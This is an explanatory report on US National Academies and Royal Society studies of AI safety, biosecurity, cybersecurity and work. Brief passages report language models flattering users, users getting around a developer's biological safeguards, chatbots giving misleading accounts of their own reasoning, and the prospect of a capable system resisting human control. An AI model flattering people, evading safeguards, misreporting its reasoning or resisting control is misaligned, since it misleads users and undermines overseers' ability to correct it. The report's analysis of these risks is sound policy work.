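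In Box S-1 of the summary, the committee distinguished its subject from the wider debate about "AI safety". It described the concerns in that debate as broader and less well defined than its own, and gave examples such as privacy, fairness, economic inequality and ethics. It left them out of the study but added that this "does not in any way imply" that they do not deserve "urgent and serious consideration". The examples do not include loss of control. The chapter on regulation mentions "existential risks" once, in a list of worries about machine learning, and does not assess them.

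The committee also limited its study to physical systems, such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It did not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots, although it acknowledged that their failure or misuse can also cause harm. The study therefore covers an AI system that controls a chemical plant, but not a chatbot that gives someone dangerous instructions for handling the same chemicals, even though the harm could be equally severe.

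### The five findings

The summary contains five numbered findings and no formal recommendations:

- **S-1:** Machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them for machine learning to reach its potential in safety-critical systems.
- **S-2:** Machine learning now matches or exceeds people in many tasks. In physical systems it offers new uses and greater efficiency, but it also brings risks such as wrong classifications and vulnerability to attack.
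- **S-3:** Machine learning components do not yet meet safety-critical standards, because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. Engineers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant to work in.
- **S-4:** Safe use requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields, and a new research agenda.
- **S-5:** Guidance on governing these systems has progressed, but regulators and industry still need new standards, regulations and testing methods.

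The committee called the first finding its most important. In conventional engineering, each part has a written specification that testers check it against. A machine learning component has a set of training examples instead. Nobody can write down precisely what makes an image contain a car, so nobody can prove that a component will always recognise one. The two communities also have little contact. The committee wrote that machine learning researchers "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks", and that companies had already put such systems into public use without ensuring they were safe.

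### The reliability gap

The third finding rests on a comparison, which the committee made several times, between the error rates of image classifiers and those required of safety-critical systems. According to the summary, the best image classifier mislabels 3 percent of pictures on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. A common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, made the same comparison in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*.

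The exact accuracy figure matters little, because a newer classifier with a tenth of the errors would still miss the target by a factor of three million. The summary's figure for "today's best-performing" classifier comes from a 2019 paper, and the first chapter uses an error rate of 5 percent instead of 3.

The committee argued that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap alone, and that engineers must therefore build systems that are more reliable than their parts. One way is to add backup channels that can take over when one fails. For example, if a camera misses an obstacle, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) may still detect it. The committee did not calculate how much redundancy its example would need.

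Suppose each channel errs on 3 percent of images and the system fails only when all its channels are wrong at once. If the channels fail independently, their error rates multiply. Five channels give a failure rate of 0.03⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is still too high. Six give 0.03⁶, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that one correct channel is enough to prevent a failure. The simplest way to make that true is for the car to brake whenever the channels disagree. But at least one of the six would be wrong on about 17 percent of images, and a car that braked that often would be useless. A majority vote would avoid the frequent braking but would need 17 channels to reach the target.

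Getting the channels to fail independently is an even bigger problem. Suppose 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that makes all the channels fail together. The system will then fail on at least 0.01 × 0.03 of images, or 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300,000 times the target, however many channels it has. To reach 10⁻⁹, no more than about one in 30 million of a channel's failures could have a shared cause.

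Shared causes of failure are common. Heavy fog can blind every camera on a vehicle, and a pedestrian behind a parked van is invisible to most sensors. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures are likely to have the same gaps. Different types of sensor share fewer weaknesses, so there is good reason to combine cameras with radar. The Air Force committee's evidence that people repeat a system's mistakes suggests that a human supervisor is not an ideal extra channel.

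The comparison also mixes two units. The classifier's 3 percent is an error rate per image, whereas engineers normally state a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. The committee gave its target without a unit. Comparing the two requires knowing how many images the system processes in an hour and how often a wrong label leads to a dangerous failure.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. At an error rate of 3 percent, the classifier would mislabel 1,080 of them, and to meet the hourly target, only about one in a trillion of those errors could cause a dangerous failure. If every joint error were dangerous, even six fully independent channels would now miss that target by a factor of about 26,000, and the system would need nine.

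Other considerations make the gap look smaller. Many labelling errors are harmless, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. A car's cameras also capture the same pedestrian in many successive pictures, so the car can recover from a mistake in one of them. But successive pictures are very similar, so a classifier that fails to recognise an unusual vehicle once may keep failing until the car hits it.

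The example therefore supports the committee's main point that a good score on an image test is poor evidence that a machine is safe. But the factor of 30 million does not measure how unsafe any particular machine is, which would require an analysis of that machine's actual hazards.

To do such an analysis, the committee said, engineers could first list the situations a system will meet, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and judge how much harm an error could do in each. They would then collect training data so that the system is most accurate where errors are most dangerous. According to the National Academies, this would be a fundamental change from ordinary machine learning, which minimises the average error and so tends to gain accuracy in common cases by losing it in rare ones. A separate team would gather its own data to test the system.

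### Four properties of a safer component

The committee asked researchers to improve four properties of machine learning components so that the rest of the system can better notice and handle a component's mistakes.

**Uncertainty quantification** means that a component outputs a confidence level for each input. Its accuracy must be high when its confidence is high, and the system must take precautions when confidence is low. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead could slow down until it gets a better view. This works only if the confidence levels are calibrated, so that predictions of where a pedestrian is heading made with 99 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time.

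**Traceability** means that engineers can trace an error back to the training data that caused it, or to conditions the system was never meant to handle. In one case, a program for telling bears from dogs had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a program can score well if the test pictures also show bears in snow and dogs elsewhere, but it can then mistake a dog in snow for a bear.

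**Competence modelling** is a component's ability to detect inputs outside what it has learned. A medical system, for example, should notice when an X-ray shows a disease that was absent from its training. To show what happens without this ability, the National Academies described a racing drone controlled by machine learning. It beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after a small change to the track.

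**Robustness** means that a component stays accurate when its input changes within a known range, such as from bad weather or deliberate interference. Researchers have made an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich by making changes to the picture too small for people to see. On one standard test of resistance to such attacks, the best systems had not reached much above 70 percent accuracy.

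Competence modelling is the hardest of the four to verify. A component can recognise an object as new only if it has learned to detect the features that make the object different. Training teaches it the features that helped tell known objects apart, and these may not be the ones that distinguish a new object. Engineers can test it on objects held back from training, but they have to assume that future new objects will resemble those. The committee acknowledged that nobody can check this assumption before the system goes into use.

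This creates some tension with Finding S-3, which calls for verified accuracy in all the conditions a system is meant to handle. Engineers may come close to that in a closed setting such as a warehouse, but they cannot on public roads, where new kinds of vehicle and obstacle keep appearing. The committee wanted systems in such "open worlds" to detect new things after release, collect data on them and retrain. This policy is sensible, but it means some of the evidence for safety will arrive only after the public is exposed to the system.

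### Foundation models

Most general-purpose AI uses foundation models, which are large models that developers train on huge general datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. The committee saw clear advantages in these models' versatility, which could help where conditions vary. Large language models, which are foundation models for text, can also translate an engineer's ordinary description of a requirement into the formal language that verification software needs.

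The National Academies committee still judged that large language models fell short of safety standards and were "not yet ready to be used in safety-critical applications". The models invent facts, tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and can be deliberately manipulated. Their size also makes it virtually impossible to trace an output back to its cause.

This evidence goes only to the end of 2024, and models have become far more capable since. Greater accuracy would weaken the objection about invented facts, but it would not make a model easier to trace or verify. The committee reported that the best methods for proving properties of neural networks worked on small research datasets and were "orders of magnitude" behind the image models then in use. It saw no feasible way to scale them to foundation models. A developer who wants to use a language model to control a machine would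 have to answer the objection about tracing and verification, however well the model performs in tests.

### The research agenda

The study lists ten research gaps at the end of its technical chapters. Several concern data: tools for specifying what data a component needs, and public test sets for safety-critical tasks, with ratings of how much harm each error would cause. Others concern the components, including learning methods that hold up when conditions change, ways to prevent false associations like the one between bears and snow, better explanations, and better measures of uncertainty. The rest concern verification, testing and safety metrics.

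The committee thought the testing of whole systems was especially neglected. Researchers usually test a model by itself, on data similar to its training data. They have done much less to test complete machines in their real surroundings, and very little to measure whether a machine can recover from something unexpected. The committee wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, because a model that is accurate at release may not stay accurate.

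The agenda does not rank the gaps by priority or estimate the cost of the work. Like the 57 objectives for the Air Force, it leaves those decisions to funders. It is most useful to a research agency that already plans to fund work in this area and wants a list of worthwhile problems.

The committee came closest to a policy recommendation in its chapter on regulation. It argued that authorities should not wait for accidents before investigating safety, and that manufacturers should show a system to be "sufficiently safe" before it is widely used. It also suggested review boards like those that approve medical research on people. These proposals would greatly affect companies that test self-driving cars on public roads, but they are not among the five findings.

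### Early use of the 2025 study

The study came out in October 2025, and its visible influence so far is modest. Lab Manager, a trade publication, applied its lessons to scientific laboratories that use AI, a setting the committee had not specifically studied. No regulator or funding agency appears to have publicly adopted the agenda yet. New safety standards usually take years, so the lack of adoption so far is weak evidence about the study's eventual effect.

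The New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* also identifies reliability, interpretability and the ability to intervene as the main obstacles to using machine learning in safety-critical settings. Unlike the academies, it proposes a budget of $1.5 billion over five years and favours one technique, neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Its executive summary does not mention the academies' study, so the similarity may simply reflect a problem well known among engineers. The academies' committee thought that neuro-symbolic systems might make decisions easier to explain, but noted that they worked mainly in simulations and had trouble with complex or unfamiliar environments.

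## US National Academies assessments of AI in biology, cyberattack and work

The US National Academies have come closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk in a 2025 consensus study of AI and biosecurity, which means protecting people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms and toxins. In 2026 they published a shorter paper by three experts on AI and cyberattacks. They have also studied AI and jobs at the request of Congress, which asked for the study almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

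### The charge for the biology study

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 led the Department of Defense to commission a study of AI and biology from the National Academies. The study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order.

The committee was to assess how AI could increase biosecurity risks, what dangers might come from training AI on the government's biological data, and how AI could reduce the risks, according to the National Academies' project page. It was to concentrate on transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic. The study was therefore mainly about catastrophic harm, unlike most academy work on AI.

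The committee had 12 members. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design co-chaired it. Other members came from Microsoft, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and several universities. The committee held three public meetings between August and October 2024. Speakers included John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

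The committee used no classified information and did not intend its report as a threat assessment. It assessed what the technology could do but not who might want to misuse it.

The study was also limited to "AI-enabled biological tools", which the National Academies defined in the introduction as applications built on models trained on biological data, such as gene and protein sequences. This included language models trained on such data but excluded general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, although the committee did consider how chatbots might one day help people operate the specialist tools.

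A design tool might help a skilled team make something worse than what already exists, whereas a chatbot might help an unskilled person make something already known. The committee could have studied both, because its charge covered AI in general, "including" models trained on biological data, but it left out chatbots. It noted that most existing risk assessments concerned chatbots and that there was very little empirical research on the risks of biological tools.

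### What AI could and could not design

Biological weapons are much older than AI, so the committee asked how much AI adds to the danger. It called this addition "capability uplift" and assessed it for three harmful uses:

- **Designing molecules such as toxins.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably stay local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Existing tools might predict a few relevant traits, but poor data and the complexity of biology limited them.
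- **Designing a new virus.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one. It considered this the most serious capability AI might bring.

One of the committee's two main reasons for the limits was a shortage of data. AlphaFold, the best-known AI model in biology, was trained to predict protein structures from about 200,000 examples that laboratories had contributed to a single public database over decades. Scientists had no comparable dataset on what makes a virus spread or cause disease. The committee therefore treated new datasets as the best early warning of new AI capabilities.

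The other reason was laboratory work. Somebody has to make and test whatever an AI model designs, and this takes skill, equipment and many failed attempts. The National Academies committee wrote in its chapter on risks that better biological models would not remove this bottleneck. Automated laboratories might remove it, and the committee wanted the government to watch their development.

Laboratory work limits some uses of AI more than others, because a single protein, such as a therapeutic antibody, is much easier to make than a whole virus. The committee therefore expected large benefits for medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists waited six weeks after the release of the virus's genetic sequence for the structure of its spike protein, which they needed for vaccine design. The committee thought AI could now predict a similar structure in hours.

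### Seven recommendations, one about misuse

Only one of the committee's seven recommendations was mainly about detecting dangerous capabilities. Three concerned defence against disease: research on infectious agents and surveillance of outbreaks, AI-designed medical treatments, and a public-private partnership that the government could activate in an emergency. The other three asked federal agencies to fund, protect and organise biological data for training AI.

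To address misuse, the committee recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, develop an "if-then" strategy. Agencies would decide in advance which developments should prompt them to act. For example, if an AI model could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, they would assess the risk that someone might use it to develop a weapon. The strategy would spare researchers from restrictions based on guesses about the future. It depends on good thresholds, which the committee left the agencies to choose.

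This recommendation is in some tension with the three on data. If data shortages are what keep AI from designing dangerous organisms, a national effort to collect better data could weaken that protection. The committee recognised that research could serve good and bad purposes, and said that a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful". It did not say which data, if any, the government should keep private.

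Companies that make genetic material to order commonly screen the orders for dangerous sequences. The National Academies called this screening a critical but imperfect checkpoint, and the committee concluded that it needed more research, including on how AI could improve it.

Limiting access to AI tools also has drawbacks. Jason McLellan, a vaccine researcher, told the committee about a team that wanted to use a version of AlphaFold to design a vaccine against mpox. The developers had blocked work on certain viruses, and the team waited several weeks for permission.

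### AI-designed viral genomes

In September 2025, six months after the study came out, a team posted a paper that complicated the committee's judgement about new viruses. The team had used AI to design bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, animals or plants. The journal *Science* published the work in August 2026.

The researchers produced thousands of candidate genomes with two AI models and selected nearly 300. They made 285 of these, and 16, or about one in 18, yielded working phages, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than a natural phage did. A mixture of them also worked against bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which suggests a possible use in medicine.

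Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute led the team, whose work soon helped to make one of the committee's statements out of date. Hie had also written the academies' background paper on AI models, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie 2025), which the committee published as an appendix.

The wording of that statement varied, which affects how well it has held up. Fuller (2025) wrote in the academies' press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, that no AI tool could design "a completely new virus". The committee's conclusion was narrower and concerned transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential". That conclusion still holds because phages do not infect people.

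Whether the broad version of the claim holds depends on what counts as new. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote 2026), the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in phages, argued that the viruses were not really novel. The blogger compared the model to one trained on many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then given the opening line and asked for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. In eukaryote's view, the result would show that the model had learned the poem, not that it could write poetry. The blogger still wanted this line of research to stop.

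This is a fair objection to calling the phages completely new, but it matters less for safety. A close variant of a known virus can behave differently from the original, as the phages that overcame bacterial resistance did. The committee also assessed changes to existing pathogens as a separate risk, so its concerns would still cover a variant.

The phages also test the if-then strategy. With one success in 18, an agency could argue either way about whether the team's models "predictably" generated a new virus, and the committee gave no success rate for deciding. The committee's reliance on data as an early warning also looks less secure, because the models had learned from genetic sequences, which it had named as one of the few kinds of biological data already in good supply. An agency that watched only for new kinds of data could have missed this advance, though one that also tested new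 models, as the committee recommended, would have had a better chance of catching it.

In a commentary published with the phage paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, in place of voluntary safeguards. The committee had described the existing rules, which applied to federally funded research, but had not recommended a general law.

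Readers can easily mistake an outdated judgement for a current one. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a University of Virginia commentary from February 2026, praised the committee's "clear-eyed assessment of current capabilities" and repeated that no AI tool could design a working virus from scratch, although the phage paper had by then been public for almost five months.

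### Chatbots in the laboratory

The best later evidence on laboratory work concerns chatbots, which the committee had excluded. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

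The chatbots made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

These figures support the committee's view that practical laboratory work is a serious obstacle, but they are weaker evidence that chatbots do not help. With only nine successes, the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The chatbot group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included the possibility of no effect.

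The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old, with participants who were new to the work, so it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the models of late 2026.

AI developers have their own thresholds for this risk, and they apply them to the general-purpose models that the committee set aside. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new types. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The same doubt applies to the committee's if-then strategy, which also depends on someone noticing a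 new capability in time.

Chatbot safeguards can cause the same difficulty as the block on mpox research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. The company described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant any harm, but their success shows that determined people can get past the safeguards.

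The committee's findings on design tools have mostly held up within their original limits. The study's scope is a bigger problem today. It includes little about chatbots, although the developers of the leading ones now treat biological misuse as a main risk.

### The cybersecurity consultation

The academies used a faster format for cybersecurity, the rapid expert consultation, which is a short reviewed paper that presents its authors' views. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), released on 24 June 2026, examined whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Nadya Bliss works at Arizona State University and Giovanni Vigna at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Paul England, a former Microsoft engineer, is the only one of the three identified on the title page as an academy member.

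The Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund paid for the work through a programme for rapid responses to new scientific problems. This let the academies take up an urgent subject without a federal contract.

The authors expected attackers to benefit from AI first. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to protect every system all the time. AI can also speed up an attacker's work more easily than a defender's. An AI agent can search for flaws, write code to exploit them and try again with little effort when it fails. A hospital that learns of a flaw must test the repair, schedule it and make sure it does not disable something patients depend on. AI can help with each of these steps, but people in several departments still have to coordinate them.

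AI also lets less capable people carry out cyberattacks. Bliss told ASU News in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to require "a pretty sophisticated attacker".

The authors thought the advantage could move to defenders over a longer period. Most organisations check their security from time to time, but with AI they could continuously find and repair flaws and use mathematical methods to prove that important software behaves as intended. AI that draws on a view of the whole network should also help defenders more, because attackers usually lack that view. The authors gave no date for the change and said it would depend on investment and better coordination. England called the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in the academies' press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin 2026).

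Nobody can yet measure how far this shift has gone, because there is no widely accepted way to compare how well AI systems attack or defend, or to track changes over time. The executive summary published by the National Academies warns that AI's abilities in this field are advancing faster than the methods for evaluating them. There were good reasons to forecast that attackers would benefit first, but without an agreed measure, the forecast could not show by how much or provide a way to recognise when defenders catch up.

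The authors considered three ways to delay the spread of dangerous AI abilities: controlling who may use the most advanced models, restricting exports of the hardware needed to run them, and limiting distribution of the models themselves. They expected these measures to slow the spread but not stop it, because developers in many countries release models that anyone can download. They argued that security would depend more on resilient systems than on restricted access in the long run.

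### What the format ruled out

The statement of task covered steps that governments and companies might take in response to AI, but barred the authors from giving "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice". They could therefore describe a measure and judge its likely effect, but not recommend it.

The cybersecurity paper states that the basic level of cybersecurity across society "must rise", which most readers would take as advice. But it does not name anyone to act on this, so nobody has to answer for ignoring it. The biology committee told named agencies what to do, and a member of Congress could ask those agencies whether they had done it.

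The paper still went through review by five outside security specialists, including the cryptographer Paul Kocher, and an academy member oversaw the process.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Less than six months later, AI exposed a problem in cryptography, a subject deliberately left out of the National Academies' paper. The paper lists cryptography among several areas that AI was affecting and that might need "separate analysis". Kocher was one of the reviewers, which suggests that the omission was due to the paper's scope and not a lack of expertise.

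On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. The companies had told the US government before the announcement and were withholding their methods.

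The episode fits much of what Bliss and colleagues had argued. The companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models to gain time, but acknowledged that other laboratories might make the same discoveries. Even with their wealth and an early warning, the two companies will need months to defend their own systems by moving them to the newer standards. They had planned to do this over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

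Bliss and colleagues expected AI to help attackers sooner than defenders, but in this case developers who wanted the problem fixed found the weakness and reported it to the government. This supports testing models thoroughly before release, but it does not show that defenders have the overall advantage, since nobody knows whether an attacker has found the same weakness and kept quiet.

A flaw in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is also harder to repair than most software flaws. A software company can fix its product and send customers an update, but every organisation that relies on a weak cryptographic method has to replace it, including many that may not know where they use it. The paper's general advice about resilience applies here, but it includes no guidance on which systems a bank should replace first.

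### AI and the future of work

The third publication, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), concerns economic change, and its conclusions are the most tentative. Congress requested it in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Tom Mitchell chaired the committee. The National Academies first released the text in November 2024.

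The committee saw AI mainly as a source of productivity, meaning the amount that workers produce in an hour. In its chapter on productivity, the National Academies called productivity growth the most important long-run influence on living standards, and AI the most promising general-purpose technology of the present era. General-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity before AI, affect nearly every industry.

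The committee doubted the more alarming forecasts of job losses. It cited a 2017 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that put 47 percent of US employment at high risk from automation, and it described broad forecasts of this kind as "highly speculative". The committee also pointed out that labour was becoming scarcer in the United States, which made widespread unemployment from technology less likely.

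This argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for particular workers. A shortage of nurses does not help a translator who has lost work to AI, unless the translator can retrain. The argument also assumes that employers will still need people for most tasks. If AI systems could do nearly all of them at lower cost, a shortage of workers would give employers another reason to automate.

The committee considered it "impossible" to predict exactly how AI would affect society, according to Social Science Space's *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (2024). It also thought that employers, researchers and policymakers could influence the outcome by designing AI to complement human expertise. The committee wanted the country to get better at detecting and responding to changes in the labour market, as Work Shift reported in *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*, and that advice is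 useful whichever forecast turns out to be right.

The chairs made bolder claims in public. In January 2025, Bloomberg Law ran the headline *AI Could Double Productivity Within Decade, Top Researchers Say*. Doubling output per hour in ten years would be a very large change, requiring growth of about 7.2 percent every year. The claim would be far more modest if the chairs meant that the growth rate could double.

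US data from 2026 do not show either kind of doubling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". AI had become far more capable over the same period, so the committee was wise to separate technical progress from its economic effects. Gains may still come later, as companies reorganise their work around AI.

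Workers' share of income fits the argument from scarcity less well, because scarce workers would normally be able to bargain for more. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Many things besides AI affect this share, so the figure does not show that AI caused the fall. But workers can keep their jobs and still receive a smaller share of what the economy produces.

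### The academies' own account

In the feature story of 24 September 2026 that highlighted these three publications, Kearney wrote that the academies had been "at the forefront" of efforts to understand what advances in AI mean for researchers and society. Kearney also mentioned a group of experts that the National Academy of Sciences convened in 2024 to consider the responsible use of AI in research. Neil Shubin, the academy's president, called AI "one of those transformational technologies" on which the academies help guide decision-makers.

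Kearney named no study of loss of control, and did not mention the 2025 study of safety-critical machine learning even though it was entirely about safety. Of the publications in the story, the cybersecurity paper comes closest to discussing loss of control. Bliss and colleagues noted that AI systems offer no clear guarantees about their behaviour, and that an agent's errors can spread through automated work before anyone intervenes. They treated this as a security weakness and did not ask whether people could regain control of a highly capable system that resisted them.

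The National Academies' main page on AI lists more of their work, on subjects from weather forecasting to cancer care. It includes one perspective piece from April 2022, *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, but no study of how people might lose that control.

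## The Royal Society and the other British academies, 2017 to 2026

The Royal Society's main publications on AI are a 2017 report on machine learning, a 2019 briefing on how to explain AI decisions and a 2024 report on AI in scientific research. The Society can choose its own policy subjects, while the US academies usually need a sponsor, so its choices are better evidence of what an academy considers important. In November 2023, the Society and Britain's three other national academies issued a short statement that mentioned existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

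### Machine learning in 2017

The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) came from a project that began in November 2015. Its working group asked what machine learning could do over the next five to ten years and what might hold it back. Ten years from publication is April 2027, so the period includes the release of ChatGPT and the rapid progress since.

Peter Donnelly, an Oxford statistician, chaired the group of 14, which included Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind. Three of the academics took posts at Uber, Amazon and DeepMind during the project. All the members declared potential conflicts of interest. Four outside experts reviewed the text before the Society's Council approved it.

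To find out what the public thought about machine learning, the Society worked with the polling company Ipsos MORI to survey 978 people and then hold discussions in Birmingham, Huddersfield, London and Oxford. Only 9 percent of those surveyed had heard the term "machine learning", though 89 percent knew of at least one of its uses. People in the discussions worried that machine learning systems would harm them, make services less personal, narrow their choices or take their jobs, a concern they raised without prompting.

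Loss of control was not a main theme, but the organisers had built the discussions around particular uses, such as healthcare, policing and marketing. People discussing a system that reads medical scans have little reason to ask whether a far more capable system would stay under human control. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that participants were unconcerned about the future of AI, though it is good evidence of what they thought about the AI of the time.

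Many of the recommendations concerned data. The Royal Society wanted the government to release more public-sector data in forms that machines could analyse, with binding legal limits on the use of sensitive datasets. It doubted that individual consent still protected people. Up to a third of people said they usually read a website's terms and conditions, but server records suggested that 1 percent did. Machine learning could also infer private facts from harmless-looking data, such as a person's political views from their Facebook "Likes". The Society was already preparing a separate study of data governance with the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences.

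It saw no similar need for general rules on the algorithms, and wrote that it was "not appropriate to set up governance structures for machine learning per se". It argued first that these algorithms are just computer programs, and nobody would propose one set of rules for all programs. It added that most uses were uncontroversial, and that the difficult questions varied so much by sector that transport, medical and financial regulators were better placed to answer them.

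This view made sense for systems that each did one job. It fits general-purpose AI less well, because the same chatbot can give medical advice, write software and help someone plan a fraud. A medical regulator can set rules for medical advice, but it has no obvious authority over the model itself.

The working group found that published job forecasts disagreed too much to base policy on. In one, 35 percent of UK jobs had a better than two-in-three chance of being automated over the coming decades. In another, machines could already do most of the tasks in only 10 percent of jobs. The group therefore favoured "no regrets" measures that would be useful whichever forecast was right, such as teaching more people to work with data. It also called for urgent thought about how to share the gains. The US committee on AI and work was similarly cautious about job forecasts seven years later.

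The group also wanted more research on interpretability, or how well people can understand how a system reaches its results. One of its examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to develop complications or die. The model rated patients who also had asthma as lower-risk, because hospitals had treated such patients more intensively and more of them had survived. A hospital that followed the model might have given them less care. Researchers found the error because they could examine how each input affected the prediction. Publishing the program's code would not have revealed it, since code does not show what a system has learned from its data.

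The Royal Society mentioned human-level AI only briefly, writing that it was "still some time from being delivered" and that the date was unclear. A section on "security and control" dealt mostly with cyberattacks on connected devices. It ended by calling for research to keep systems "under control of the rightful user" and to address their unintended consequences. The first part of that request is about the wrong person taking control of a machine, rather than a machine that nobody can control. The recommendation on research priorities includes security but does not mention control.

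Some press coverage was more reassuring than the report. IBTimes UK's *Will robots take over our jobs?* presented the report as "an antidote to fear mongering" and said in its list of key points that humans would always be in control. The working group had warned that machine learning systems lack common sense and may therefore fail "in a serious or brittle manner".

### Explainable AI in 2019

The Royal Society returned to interpretability in a policy briefing, *Explainable AI* (2019). The table lists the methods the briefing describes and their weaknesses, some of which come from the 2017 report.

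| Method | What a person can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the algorithm | The procedure the system follows | Does not show what the system learned from its data |
| Using a simple model, such as a short list of rules | How the whole system works | Can be less accurate on complex problems |
| Splitting the system into stages | What it found at an intermediate step | Does not suit every problem |
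| Training a second model to imitate the first | Roughly how an opaque system behaves | The two models may reach the same answer in different ways |
| Mapping the most influential inputs | Which parts of an image or record mattered most | Gives little idea of how the system used them |
| Giving a counterfactual | What would have to change to get a different result | Applies to one case at a time |

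The best method depends on who is asking. Someone refused a loan wants to know why, while the developer needs to know when the system is likely to perform badly.

Splitting a system into stages has shown promise in medicine. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital used more than 14,000 retinal scans to build a system from two neural networks. One marks signs of disease, such as bleeding, on a map of the eye. The other uses the map to suggest a diagnosis, with a confidence level. A doctor can inspect the map before deciding whether to accept the suggestion.

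Explanations can also reveal personal data or help people cheat. If a tax authority published the signs of evasion it looks for, evaders would learn to avoid them. In citizens' juries in 2018, jurors put accuracy first in healthcare but wanted explanations in criminal justice, where a person may need to challenge a decision.

The briefing warned that an explanation can be convincing and still be wrong. The Royal Society cited a study which found that social media users were given consistently misleading reasons for seeing particular adverts, and it was concerned that users would trust such explanations too much. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer can mislead in the same way, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer. The point also bears on loss of control, since operators who rely on an AI system's account of its own behaviour could miss a dangerous fault.

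The Society has since archived the web pages for both projects, *Machine learning* and *Explainable AI*, with a notice on each that the content may not represent the Society's current position.

### The Bletchley Park summit

In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, senior AI researchers began to warn publicly of existential risk. In a blog post after the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Adrian Smith (2023), then president of the Royal Society, acknowledged that some of these researchers were Fellows of the Society.

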